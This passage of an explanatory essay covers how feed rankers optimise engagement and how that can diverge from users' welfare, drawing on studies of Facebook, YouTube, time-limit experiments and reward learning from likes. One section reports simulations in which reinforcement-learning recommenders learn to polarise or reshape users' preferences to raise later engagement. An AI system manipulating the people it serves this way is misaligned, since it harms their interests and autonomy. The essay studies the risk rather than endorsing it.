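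Facebook denied that it had made people angry for profit. Zuckerberg called the argument illogical, because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry content, and pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Both replies have some merit, but they concern the company's motives and the general causes of polarisation. The documents support the narrower claim that the weights favoured posts that provoked people, and that staff knew this well before the company removed the weight on anger.

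The measure failed mainly because it could not distinguish the conversations Facebook wanted from hostile ones. Sixty people consoling a bereaved friend and sixty strangers insulting each other under a news article both produce sixty comments. The multipliers for friendship helped, but public posts still rose in the ranking when people argued over them.

### How the loop closes

A ranker learns from how people respond to the posts it has already shown them, so it has a lot of data on posts it ranked highly and almost none on those it ranked low.

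Suppose two clips would each draw a comment from 10% of viewers. An app tries each clip on 200 people, and by luck the first gets 24 comments and the second gets 16. The ranker estimates their comment rates at 12% and 8%, so it shows the first clip to another 10,000 people. The first estimate soon falls to about 10%, but that is still higher than 8%, so the app never shows the second clip again. The ranker corrects overestimates this way, but underestimates remain because it stops collecting data on those clips.

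Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much early luck affects a song's popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could not see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. In those worlds the popular songs became more popular, and different songs came first in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th when people chose independently finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but much of a song's success depended on chance.

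Engineers know about these problems and can reduce them. Covington and colleagues trained YouTube's model on all viewing, including of videos that people found on other websites, because new videos would otherwise hardly ever have surfaced. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a part of YouTube's later ranker that estimates how much of a video's success came from its position on the screen, so that this effect can be discounted. X gives some new posts from small accounts a trial around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. Such trials slightly reduce engagement, since they show people posts other than the ones they are predicted to like best.

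The records also overrepresent people who use an app heavily. If a tenth of users watch 300 clips a day and the rest watch 30, the heavy users produce more than half of the records. A model trained on the raw log would learn mostly from their behaviour. Covington and colleagues dealt with this by taking the same number of examples from every user.

Quick responses have a similar advantage over slow ones. ByteDance, TikTok's developer, described a recommender called *Monolith* (2022) that can pass new behaviour to the live model within minutes. A skip or a like can affect what someone sees later in the same session. A viewer may regret the evening the next morning, but by then the model has already learned from several hundred of their quick responses.

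Even a counting error can distort a feed's ranking. Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste care au invadat rețeaua* reports that Musk apologised for poor videos on X after staff found that its iPhone app had been counting viewing time twice. In Playtech's simplified example, a video that someone abandoned after four seconds would have counted for eight, so clips that people were leaving looked more gripping than they were. Musk expected the correction to reduce the number of bad clips.

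### What happens when likes count for more

D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues built a small news site to observe such a loop (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2025). They first showed 432 Americans ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, in random order. Each participant clicked on one and then said whether they would "like" or share it.

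Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with strong views said they would like or share about half of the articles they had read, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

In the next stage, 1,534 people took part, and each person's choices reordered the list for later participants. In one version, everybody shared the same ranking, and only clicks counted. In the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings, each based only on their own group's choices, and an article that someone clicked on and would like or share gained 101 points instead of one. Clicks on extreme articles from the participant's own side were about 20% higher in the second version, mostly replacing clicks on centrist articles. Strongly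 right-wing articles had an average position of 7.7 in the shared ranking and 3.2 in the right-wing participants' ranking.

The mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People with strong views press the buttons more often, the ranking counts those presses, and readers with milder views on the same side click on whatever is at the top. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain what happened at Facebook after 2018.

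The size of the effect is less certain. The experiment changed the personalisation and the reward for likes together, so it cannot separate their effects. In the team's simulations, most of the polarisation came from personalisation, while the reward for likes mainly favoured extreme articles. That reward was also very strong, with a like counting as much as a hundred clicks. The statistical tests treat every click as independent, but earlier participants shaped the list each person saw, so the results probably look firmer than they are. An extreme article is also not necessarily a shallow one, and the study recorded what people clicked on but not whether they were glad to have read it.

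### When a feed strengthens a taste

In that experiment the ranking changed while people's views stayed roughly the same. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (2021), by Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, considers what happens if tastes change too. It assumes that people drift slightly towards the kinds of content they already respond well to and away from the rest. The recommender scores each item for each user and is more likely to show items with higher scores. A setting called β controls how strongly it favours the highest-scoring items.

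Under these assumptions, the user's preferences provably never settle at a stable point. The chance that the user will enjoy something keeps rising towards certainty if it starts slightly above 50%, and dwindles if it starts slightly below.

A simplified version shows how small changes in taste can add up. Let s be the strength of a person's taste for some kind of video, and let the chance of a positive reaction be 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that s = 0 means 50%. If someone starts at s = 0.1, a 52% chance, and each viewing strengthens the taste by 1%, then after 300 viewings s is about 2 and the chance is 88%. Heavy users of a short-video app can watch 300 clips in a day or two, though their tastes are unlikely to change that quickly.

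In the team's simulations, a higher β speeds up the process. Problematic content can also come to fill much of a person's recommendations even when it is rare on the platform, provided the person had some liking for it at the start. A low overall rate of harmful posts can therefore hide a high rate for a few people.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that people's preferences drift towards what they watch. People also get bored, and in a model with enough boredom, their preferences would move away from whatever they had just watched. The framework does not establish how often familiarity leads to liking.

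The researchers also ran a test on a large video platform. They lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed, for users who had been seeing a lot of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2%.

If the ranker had already been getting as much engagement as possible, this restriction could not have increased it. The most likely explanation is that the ranker predicted responses one video at a time and missed each video's effect on the rest of the visit. People may have watched the borderline clips and then closed the app sooner, or stopped exploring anything else. The result suggests that some shallow content reduces engagement as well as goodwill towards the company. However, the company ran the test itself, on one type of content, and more engagement does not prove that people were happier.

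### Rankers that plan ahead

A company could try to fix this short-sightedness by training the ranker to maximise engagement over a longer period. It can do so with *reinforcement learning*, in which software adjusts its choices by trial and error according to the rewards that follow. The ranker then favours whatever brings the largest total:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the engagement in this session, r₂ the engagement in the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future sessions count.

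This means the ranker can also raise its total by changing what a viewer likes. Suppose a viewer watches for 10 minutes a session when the app shows her clock repairs. If it shows her angry political clips instead, she watches for only 8 minutes in each of the first five sessions, but then acquires a taste for them and watches for 14 minutes in every later session. With γ = 0.5, the clock repairs have the higher total, 20 to about 16. With γ = 0.9, the political clips do, by about 115 to 100. The ranker can discover this without any concept of taste, just by learning from the records that viewers who saw certain clips early on watched for longer later.

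The same method could introduce someone to jazz, another acquired taste, and she might be grateful. The danger is that the formula scores both changes only by the minutes they add. A ranker could also score higher by making someone's interests narrower and more predictable, because predictable people are easier to satisfy.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a standard learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users whose views could shift. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues got a similar result in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They also found that penalising a ranker for moving preferences too far could prevent the manipulation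 while still producing engagement. In both studies the researchers wrote the rules for how users changed, so the simulations show that an algorithm can find and exploit such a weakness if people have it.

Companies do use rankers of this kind. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), by Chen, Beutel and colleagues, describes one that ran on YouTube. According to Kevin Roose in the *New York Times*, Minmin Chen said in a talk that it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending what was familiar. That may only mean broadening their interests. The system added up rewards over four to ten hours, according to the paper. That is long enough to influence an evening's viewing, but probably too short for the system to be rewarded for a change in taste that takes months. The Chinese video app Kuaishou has gone further by training a ranker to bring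 people back to the app sooner and more often, as its engineers reported in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023).

Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed ranker raised later engagement by changing what people like. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. If someone watches more political clips each month, her tastes may have changed on their own, or the ranker may have got better at finding what she already wanted. A company could test for the effect by giving some users a ranker that optimises for long-term engagement and others one that optimises only for immediate engagement, then after a year showing both groups the same varied selection and comparing what they choose, but none has published such a trial.

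A recommender may not need to plan ahead to change its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated recommenders trained only to predict the next click. When an outer process repeatedly copied the most successful versions and discarded the rest, it could favour versions that changed the users. A company that keeps whichever ranker wins its A/B tests runs a similar selection process, and the longer its tests last, the more a gradual change in users' tastes can affect which version wins.

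## Why longer use can mean less value to the user

Even if a feed never changes anyone's tastes, a longer visit can be worth less to the user than a shorter one. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out when this happens, using the impulsive and forward-looking selves described earlier. The platform in their model tries to help its users but can observe only how long they stay.

### A session with two decision-makers

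In the model, a person watches clips one at a time. After each clip, there is a probability q that the person's forward-looking or reflective self still wants more. Each clip is worth v on average to that self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Every clip also takes time that the person could have spent on something else worth W. A wanted clip therefore brings a net gain of v − W, and an unwanted one brings a loss of W.

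The impulsive self doesn't plan. After each clip, it makes the person watch the next one with probability p, before the reflective self has considered leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. Moreishness makes no difference while the reflective self wants to keep watching. Once the reflective self wants to stop, the person can leave only after a clip that doesn't tempt the impulsive self to continue.

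The wanted part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average. If q is 0.9, the reflective self has a one in ten chance of being finished after each clip, so this part lasts ten clips. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) clips, which is one clip if p is 0.5 and four if p is 0.8. Together they give:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means the net benefit to the reflective self, which knows how much a visit is worth on average and decides whether to open the app. If expected utility is negative, the person doesn't open the app, so engagement and utility are both zero.

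This table shows what happens if W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the engineers can change only the moreishness of the clips, and they keep whichever version produces the longest sessions. When sessions double from 10 clips to 20, the user's gain falls from 10 to zero, but the engineers see the longer sessions and conclude that users like the app more and more. If they then make the clips slightly more moreish, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

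The user's gain of zero does not depend on the numbers chosen. As long as the user still gains something from a visit, the platform can lengthen the session by making the clips slightly more moreish, without driving the user away. If the platform can change only moreishness, the longest sessions therefore leave the user with no gain.

### When engagement and value rise together

Better content lengthens sessions too. In the first of the paper's three examples, p stays at zero while the clips become more valuable and hold the reflective self's interest for longer. If v rises from 2 to 2.05 and q from 0.9 to 0.95, the average session grows from 10 clips to 20 and utility rises from 10 to 21. Maximising engagement is the right policy for this app, but an engineer who saw only the session lengths could not tell it from the app in the table.

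The paper's third example is probably closer to ordinary life, because the things that make a clip hard to leave also make it more enjoyable. Let v equal 2 + 0.4p, with everything else as in the table. When p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 10 clips to 11 and utility rises from 10 to 11. After that, sessions keep lengthening but utility falls. At p = 0.8 sessions last 14 clips and utility is 9.2, and at about p = 0.93 they last nearly 24 clips and utility is zero. A dull platform that began optimising for engagement would therefore benefit its users at first and later harm them, and its session lengths would not show when the change happened. Removing all the moreishness would also be a mistake, since users would lose the one point of utility gained as p rose to 0.5.

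Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to value for the user if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose moreishness, p, never exceeds 0.1, value, v, always lies within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed gives sessions of ten clips, with each session worth 10 to the user. Their formula then guarantees that a session on the feed with the longest sessions is worth at most about 1.2 less. A specialist app for recipes or chess lessons might come close to these conditions, but an app that can choose from every video on the internet probably doesn't.

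There is also field evidence that personalisation helps people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that consumers benefit substantially from personalised rankings compared with seeing the same bestsellers as everyone else, though some people gain much more than others. Researchers usually infer such benefits from what people choose, so the estimates are more convincing for purchases people think about carefully than for a clip they watch after dozens of others.

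Even when p is zero, engagement can be a misleading measure of value, because a long series of instructional videos scores higher than one short video that answers the question. In the model, clips with v = 1.3 and q = 0.95 produce sessions of 20 clips that are worth 6, while clips with v = 2 and q = 0.9 produce sessions of 10 clips that are worth 10.

### Signs of moreishness

A platform can learn more by counting visits as well as measuring their length. People differ in what else they could be doing. With the numbers in the table, someone whose time is worth 1 keeps visiting until p passes 0.91, but someone whose time is worth 1.5 stops at about 0.77. As the clips become more moreish, fewer people visit, and those who still do have longer sessions on average. If the clips were getting better, the number of visitors and the average session length would both rise.

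Interruptions also provide evidence. In the model, a suggested break is a clip with very little moreishness, so the reflective self regains control. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they had probably already had enough. Autoplay has the opposite effect. If turning it on increases the time people spend watching celebrity gossip far more than the time they spend on science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

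The number of choices on the screen matters for a similar reason. A viewer is more likely to find something worthwhile among ten thumbnails than among two. But if each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten and 19% with two. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the number of choices that maximises engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. They also found cases where the engagement-maximising number is lower, because a reflective self that fears getting drawn in becomes pickier about staying.

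All of this rests on strong simplifications. In the model, every clip in a session comes from the same distribution, and the feed doesn't adjust as the person watches. Users can't train the feed by ignoring clips they would rather not see, though they can in a later two-selves model, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025). Watching today also doesn't affect how much the person wants to watch tomorrow.

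The model's most doubtful assumption may be that people know what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who thinks p is 0.8 when it is really 0.95 expects to gain 6 but actually loses 9. She may realise this after a few bad visits, but until then the platform can push her net benefit below zero. The result that users quit just as their benefit runs out is therefore too optimistic for anyone who underestimates how long they will stay.

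### Losing value without impulse

A feed can also fail people with good self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar) models users who always pick whatever they value most at that moment. The feed fails them because its measure of engagement counts each pick once, whether they like the item slightly or love it.

The platform repeatedly offers two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Doing something else is worth zero on average. Each item is either popular or niche. Popular items have an average value of, say, 1 to everybody, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few enthusiasts and −1 to everyone else. If one user in a thousand is an enthusiast, niche items are worth 999 to that person, which makes their average value across all users zero. Each item's value also varies randomly, so people sometimes pick a type they usually like less.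 The platform doesn't know who the enthusiasts are and can find out only by showing niche items and seeing who picks them.

If enthusiasts are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. A user offered two popular items picks one of them about 84% of the time. An enthusiast offered a niche item would pick it almost every time. Finding an enthusiast adds only 16 percentage points to one person's engagement, although that person gains nearly a thousand times as much from each item. This gain in engagement is smaller than the engagement lost by showing niche items to the other 999 people.

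Besbes and his co-authors compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type. If the user picks the niche item, the platform keeps offering the mixture. It switches to popular items once the user's choices suggest they are less likely to be an enthusiast than they seemed at the start. When enthusiasts are very rare, a single refusal is enough to cause the switch. For a platform that gives each round 1% less weight than the one before, this policy raises average utility by 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. Even for a platform that gives no weight to future rounds, utility rises by 29%, though engagement falls by 10.6%.

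The platform loses little engagement when it tests whether a user likes niche items, because it shows a popular item alongside the niche one. In the model, a user who dislikes niche items picks something 76% of the time from a mixed pair, compared with 84% from two popular items. If the platform could show only one item at a time, replacing a popular item with a niche one would cut that user's engagement from 73% to 27%. The test is also short, since about 91% of users who aren't enthusiasts reveal this in the first round. The platform can then use what it has learned for hundreds of rounds.

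Nearly all of the 53% gain goes to one person in a thousand, or fewer, while everyone else does slightly worse during the trial. A real feed also has thousands of niches to try, which would increase the losses from exploring, although most people are probably enthusiasts about something. When the team simulated a platform that knew none of these values in advance, with tastes for niche items that varied more smoothly, exploring still brought large gains for a tiny loss of engagement in many cases, but not all.

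This problem is much easier for a company to fix than moreishness. Exploring more can help users while barely reducing engagement, whereas making a feed less moreish shortens sessions.

### How much use do people disown?

Both models show what could happen, but not how much of their actual use people would rather do without. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure this in *Digital Addiction*. For an experiment that ran from March to July 2020, they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The 1,933 people in the final sample spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

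The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, so much of their time in the apps was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, which weakens when people use them less.

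A separate random draw gave 60% of the participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their apps. Any change took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 78% had limits strict enough to affect them in the last three weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, people with the feature used the six apps for 22 minutes (16%) less a day. About half of that time went to other apps on the phone. When the researchers offered to buy the feature back for three weeks, people wanted an average of $4.20 for it, although someone who always used their phone as planned would have no reason to value it.

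The study is best known for estimating that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from an economic model that combines the two results. In the model, temptation makes people act as if an hour in the apps were worth $1.09 more than they judged beforehand. Temptation directly accounts for about 24 minutes a day, which is how much limits reduced use in their first three weeks. But using the apps more now also makes people want them more later. An extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to about a third of a minute more a day in the next, and over the long run this feedback roughly doubles the effect of temptation.

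The 16% is therefore better supported than the 31%. The model predicted that the effect of the limits would grow as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. However, they assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which they didn't, and most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger figure. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, so an app that only offered the feature would probably have had less effect.

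In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) emphasise how much people differ, estimating that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also warn that short videos have become far more popular since 2020. The experiment didn't vary what the apps showed, so we cannot tell how much of the unwanted time came from ranking rather than from boredom or carrying a phone everywhere.

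A product can also cause unwanted use without being harmful on the whole. The brief estimates the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for American social media users. It cites estimates that a single platform's benefits to Americans are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Most users would then resemble the people in the middle rows of the table, who watch more than they want but still benefit overall. These benefit estimates may be too high, however, if they leave out the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues described.

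### Whose preference counts

Calling those 48 minutes excessive gives the user's plan for the day more weight than what the user then chose to do. *Recommended Selves* (2026) defends a version of this judgement by appealing to *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wishing one didn't want to check the phone. It argues that recommender systems record behaviour that corresponds poorly to these desires. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that fast, emotional reactions make up a disproportionate share of such records. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone are ambiguous, so finding out what people prefer also takes introspection and discussion.

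That is a good reason to ask people what they think, but it doesn't follow that companies should minimise regret. One could measure regret as the difference between how long people spend on an app and how long they wanted to spend. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this difference is zero for anyone who never opens the app, however much they might have enjoyed it. In their third example, a company that eliminated the last unwanted clip would also make the other ten worse.

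Regret also depends on what people compare their evening with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* defines regret as what a user lost by following a recommendation. Someone who watched clips for two hours may feel bad because she imagines she would otherwise have studied, when she would really have watched television. She has lost much less than she thinks because her estimate of W is wrong.

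The planner can also be wrong in other ways. A nurse who sets a 20-minute limit on Sunday doesn't know that Thursday's shift will run four hours over. If participants in the experiment had kept to their own limits, they would have spent about 53 fewer minutes a day on their phones. The actual reduction in the six apps was 22 minutes, mainly because people extended the limits when they reached them. Some of those extensions were probably lapses and others sensible corrections to an unrealistic plan, but the two can't be told apart in the phone records. Many people (42%) said they already used their phones the right amount.

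Cutting back also did not clearly make people happier. Those who received the bonus scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, a small improvement that came mostly from better concentration. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. (Longer trials, in which people gave up social media entirely, come later.) Three weeks is a short time, but if people's reflective judgments about their use were always right, one might expect a larger improvement.

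Its claim is strongest when people back it with some sacrifice. When asked to choose between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24% of participants said they wanted the incentive to use their phones less, even though it might earn them less money. That is hard to dismiss as an attempt to sound respectable. The claim is weaker when people only agree in a survey that they should scroll less. It is weaker still for adolescents, who, according to the 2026 brief, may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

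The brief proposes a test for individual features that does not always favour the same self. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it when it is there, and simply engaging if they would happily allow themselves more of it in future. Autoplay might be engaging for one viewer and addictive for another, which is a reason to let people choose their settings before a session begins.

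A short delay is another compromise. Some participants who reached a limit could extend it at once, while others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes. Someone who must wait five minutes to watch more feels less temptation than someone who can watch now, but still knows far more about their day than they did when they set the limit the night before. Most phones let users override the built-in limits immediately, and Allcott and colleagues say that the right amount of friction remains an open question.

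## How likes and other feedback train users

People who use a feed adjust to its feedback, much as the ranker does. Psychologists call one such process *reward learning*. It is the human and animal counterpart of the reinforcement learning that engineers use to train some rankers. Psychologists worked out many of its rules by watching rats press levers for food. On social media, publishing a post is like pressing the lever, and the most obvious reward is a like.

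A simple version of the rule is:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward and what the person expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error carries into the next expectation. Suppose the man who repairs clocks expects 10 likes for a clip and gets 30. With a learning rate of 0.1, he now expects 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 12. If every clip gets 30 likes from then on, he expects 13.8 after the second clip and about 23 after the tenth, so the same 30 likes surprise him less each time. If his clips then go back to getting 10 likes, they repeatedly disappoint him while his expectation falls.

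A higher expectation should also make him post again sooner. Making clips in quick succession takes more effort, but waiting longer means missing the likes that another clip would have brought. Together, these two downsides come to C/t + R × t, where t is the time between clips, C is how much he minds the effort and R is the rate of likes he has come to expect. The total is lowest when t = √(C/R). If R rises by a fifth, as his expectation did after the first clip, his best wait falls by about 9%, for example from 48 hours to 44.

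### Likes and the time between posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, using just over a million posts by 4,168 people. About half the people used Instagram. The others posted pictures on three discussion sites, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening, where people had less commercial reason to post and fake likes were less of a worry.

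The team fitted two models to each person's record, one in which the person posts at a steady average pace and one in which the pace depends on past likes. The second model fitted better for about 70% of the Instagram users, even with a penalty for its added complexity. When these users' expected rate of likes was high by their own standards, they posted about 18% sooner than when it was low, a difference of roughly eight hours. On the other three sites, the differences were 8%, 16% and 18%.

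People varied a good deal in how they responded to likes. When the researchers sorted them into four groups by how they seemed to learn, one group hardly responded to likes. Instagram users with more followers also seemed to get less out of each extra like.

Records of this kind could have other explanations. Someone who becomes keen on gardening may post more often and take better pictures, which get more likes, even if the likes don't affect how often they post. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each meme received 0 to 9 likes, apparently from other participants, in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes. Likes can evidently speed up posting, at least for half an hour among strangers, and the agreement with the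 Instagram data makes it more plausible that they also do so over months.

### When posting becomes a habit

The steady-pace model was easy to beat, since few people post at exactly the same pace for years. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, ran a harder test, comparing seven models on data from 2,696 Twitter users. In one model, people post at a constant pace, and in another, their pace drifts gradually. In a third, they repeat their recent pace out of habit and ignore likes. Two others are versions of reward learning, one of which lets people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. The last two combine each version of reward learning with habit.

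The team developed its analysis on 1,138 of the users, publicly registered the plan, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. A model combining reward learning and habit fitted best in both groups, and also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Results from the two groups conflicted on whether people learn differently from good and bad surprises.

Turner and colleagues also used each model to simulate posting records. In records from the models with reward learning, the next post tended to come sooner after one that did unexpectedly well. Real users showed the same pattern but records from the other models did not, so habit alone cannot explain how the users behaved. The pattern was stronger among real users than in records from the combined models, which suggests that even the best-fitting model underestimates how much people learn from likes.

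Frequent posters relied more on habit, and their usual pace changed more slowly. Older people and men also relied more on habit, while younger people and women adjusted more to likes. These differences are small. By Turner and colleagues' figures, reliance on habit accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how often people posted, and it was not clearly connected with how happy they said they were. "Habit" here means only that people stick to their recent pace, so a journalist who posts every weekday because her editor expects it would count as habitual.

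Habit can keep people posting after the reward has faded. Suppose a woman has posted once a day for years, and then most of her friends leave the site. She now gets so few likes that, if she responded only to reward, she would wait three days between posts. But suppose habit, which repeats her last wait, has a weight of 0.8, and reward has a weight of 0.2. Her next wait is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 72 = 33.6 hours, and the one after that is about 41. She makes her next five posts in less than ten days, instead of the fifteen they would take if she responded only to likes. The company still records her as an active user, although she gets much less out of posting than she used to.

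This also affects what might help someone who wants to stop. Hiding like counts removes a reward, but it may do little for people who had largely stopped responding to likes. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface cues that set off the habit could work better for these people. They can't test this with their data, which consists of posts from 2011 to 2020, because they did not change anything users saw.

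### Are teenagers more sensitive to likes?

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) fitted Lindström and colleagues' model to 1.7 million Instagram posts collected in 2014 and 2015. The posts came from 7,718 people with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 with estimated ages of 30 to 39. The teenagers' average learning rate, a measure of sensitivity to likes, was 44% higher than the adults'.

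The two age groups overlapped almost entirely despite that seemingly large difference, because individuals within each group varied so much. The gap was 0.08 standard deviations. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher one than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. Part of this overlap probably comes from poor measurement. When the team tested its method on simulated users with known learning rates, the estimates correlated only weakly with the true values (r = 0.18), although the method did detect a difference between groups. The real gap could therefore be larger than 0.08 standard deviations. The teenagers may also have been posting to people they saw every day, whose approval would matter more to them.

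The team then recruited 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40 for an experiment with a mock feed. Participants could scroll through memes and post ones they chose from sets of six. The likes came from 40 people who had rated the memes beforehand. For the first seven minutes, every meme on offer had between 28 and 34 likes. For the next seven, the memes had between 6 and 18.

Participants rated their mood from 1 to 100 at the start, after the generous half and at the end. When the likes fell, the younger group's mood dropped by about 6 points and the adults' by about 3. The younger group finished 5 points below where they had started, and the adults finished 1 point above. Everyone had the generous half first, so the result would have been the same if teenagers simply got bored with the memes sooner than adults. A comparison group whose likes stayed high would have helped to rule this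 out.

The fall in likes also did not change the younger group's posting speed more than the adults', as we would expect it to if the younger group learned faster from likes. The team did not fit its learning model to this data because each person made only a limited number of posts in 14 minutes. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that a drop in likes upsets teenagers more than adults, but little evidence about whether it changes what teenagers do.

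### The slot-machine comparison

Critics often compare feeds to slot machines, which pay out on a *variable-ratio schedule*, where a reward comes after an unpredictable number of responses with a fixed average. A machine that paid on every tenth pull would have a fixed ratio, and a player could sensibly leave just after a win. If each pull instead has a one in ten chance of paying, the next pull is always as likely to pay as the last, so there is never an obvious moment to leave. Laboratory animals respond quickly and persistently on such schedules.

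*The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* argues that uncertain rewards keep people checking social networks in anticipation of the next one. This is partly right, since likes arrive irregularly, good clips turn up among dull ones, and swiping again takes almost no effort.

How well the comparison fits depends on what the person is doing. Swiping twice as often shows a person twice as many clips and probably more good ones, as on a ratio schedule. But checking for likes ten times an hour turns up no more of them in total than checking once, because the likes depend on other people. Psychologists call this an *interval schedule*, and in the laboratory it usually produces less frequent responses than a ratio schedule does.

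No public evidence shows that any platform deliberately calibrates rewards on a variable-ratio schedule to keep people hooked. Niazi (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a selective review of research on status and the brain, and notes that settling the question would require design records that companies have not released. According to *Citizens Versus the Internet*, Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, acknowledged that laboratory research on reward schedules had inspired its algorithms. This does not show that Tinder set the odds as a casino does.

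Public information about rankers makes it less likely that companies space out good clips on purpose. A casino needs most slot machine pulls to lose, whereas a ranker is designed to pick a clip that the viewer will respond to every time, and many of the dull clips are its mistakes. X's ranker scores each post separately, so its predictions do not depend on how long the user has gone without a good one. A company could still end up with an intermittent pattern by accident if feeds that mixed strong and weak clips did best in its A/B tests.

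### Does a like release dopamine?

People often say that every like delivers a "hit" of dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. The most direct evidence about likes and the brain comes from a study by Sherman and colleagues that Niazi describes. Teenagers looked at photographs in a simulated Instagram feed while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Photographs with many likes produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, than photographs with few.

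Scans of this kind measure changes in blood oxygen, and dopamine is only one of several possible causes of those changes. Food and money activate much the same system, so the result fits ordinary enjoyment as well as addiction. It also comes from a single study of teenagers.

In Lindström and colleagues' model, the average reward a person has been getting sets the pace of their posting. According to a credible theory, the brain's background level of dopamine tracks this average. The researchers cite an experiment in which a drug that raised dopamine made people respond faster. But their data consists of posts and likes, and they say it cannot show what happens in the brain or whether heavy use is an addiction.

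The word "hit" is also misleading because, in one of the main theories of drug addiction, dopamine drives wanting, while the pleasure of getting the drug depends mostly on other chemicals. Addicts can come to want a drug more while enjoying it less. If feeds worked like that, people would go to unusual lengths for something they no longer much liked, and researchers can test for this without a brain scanner.

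### Scrolling and short videos

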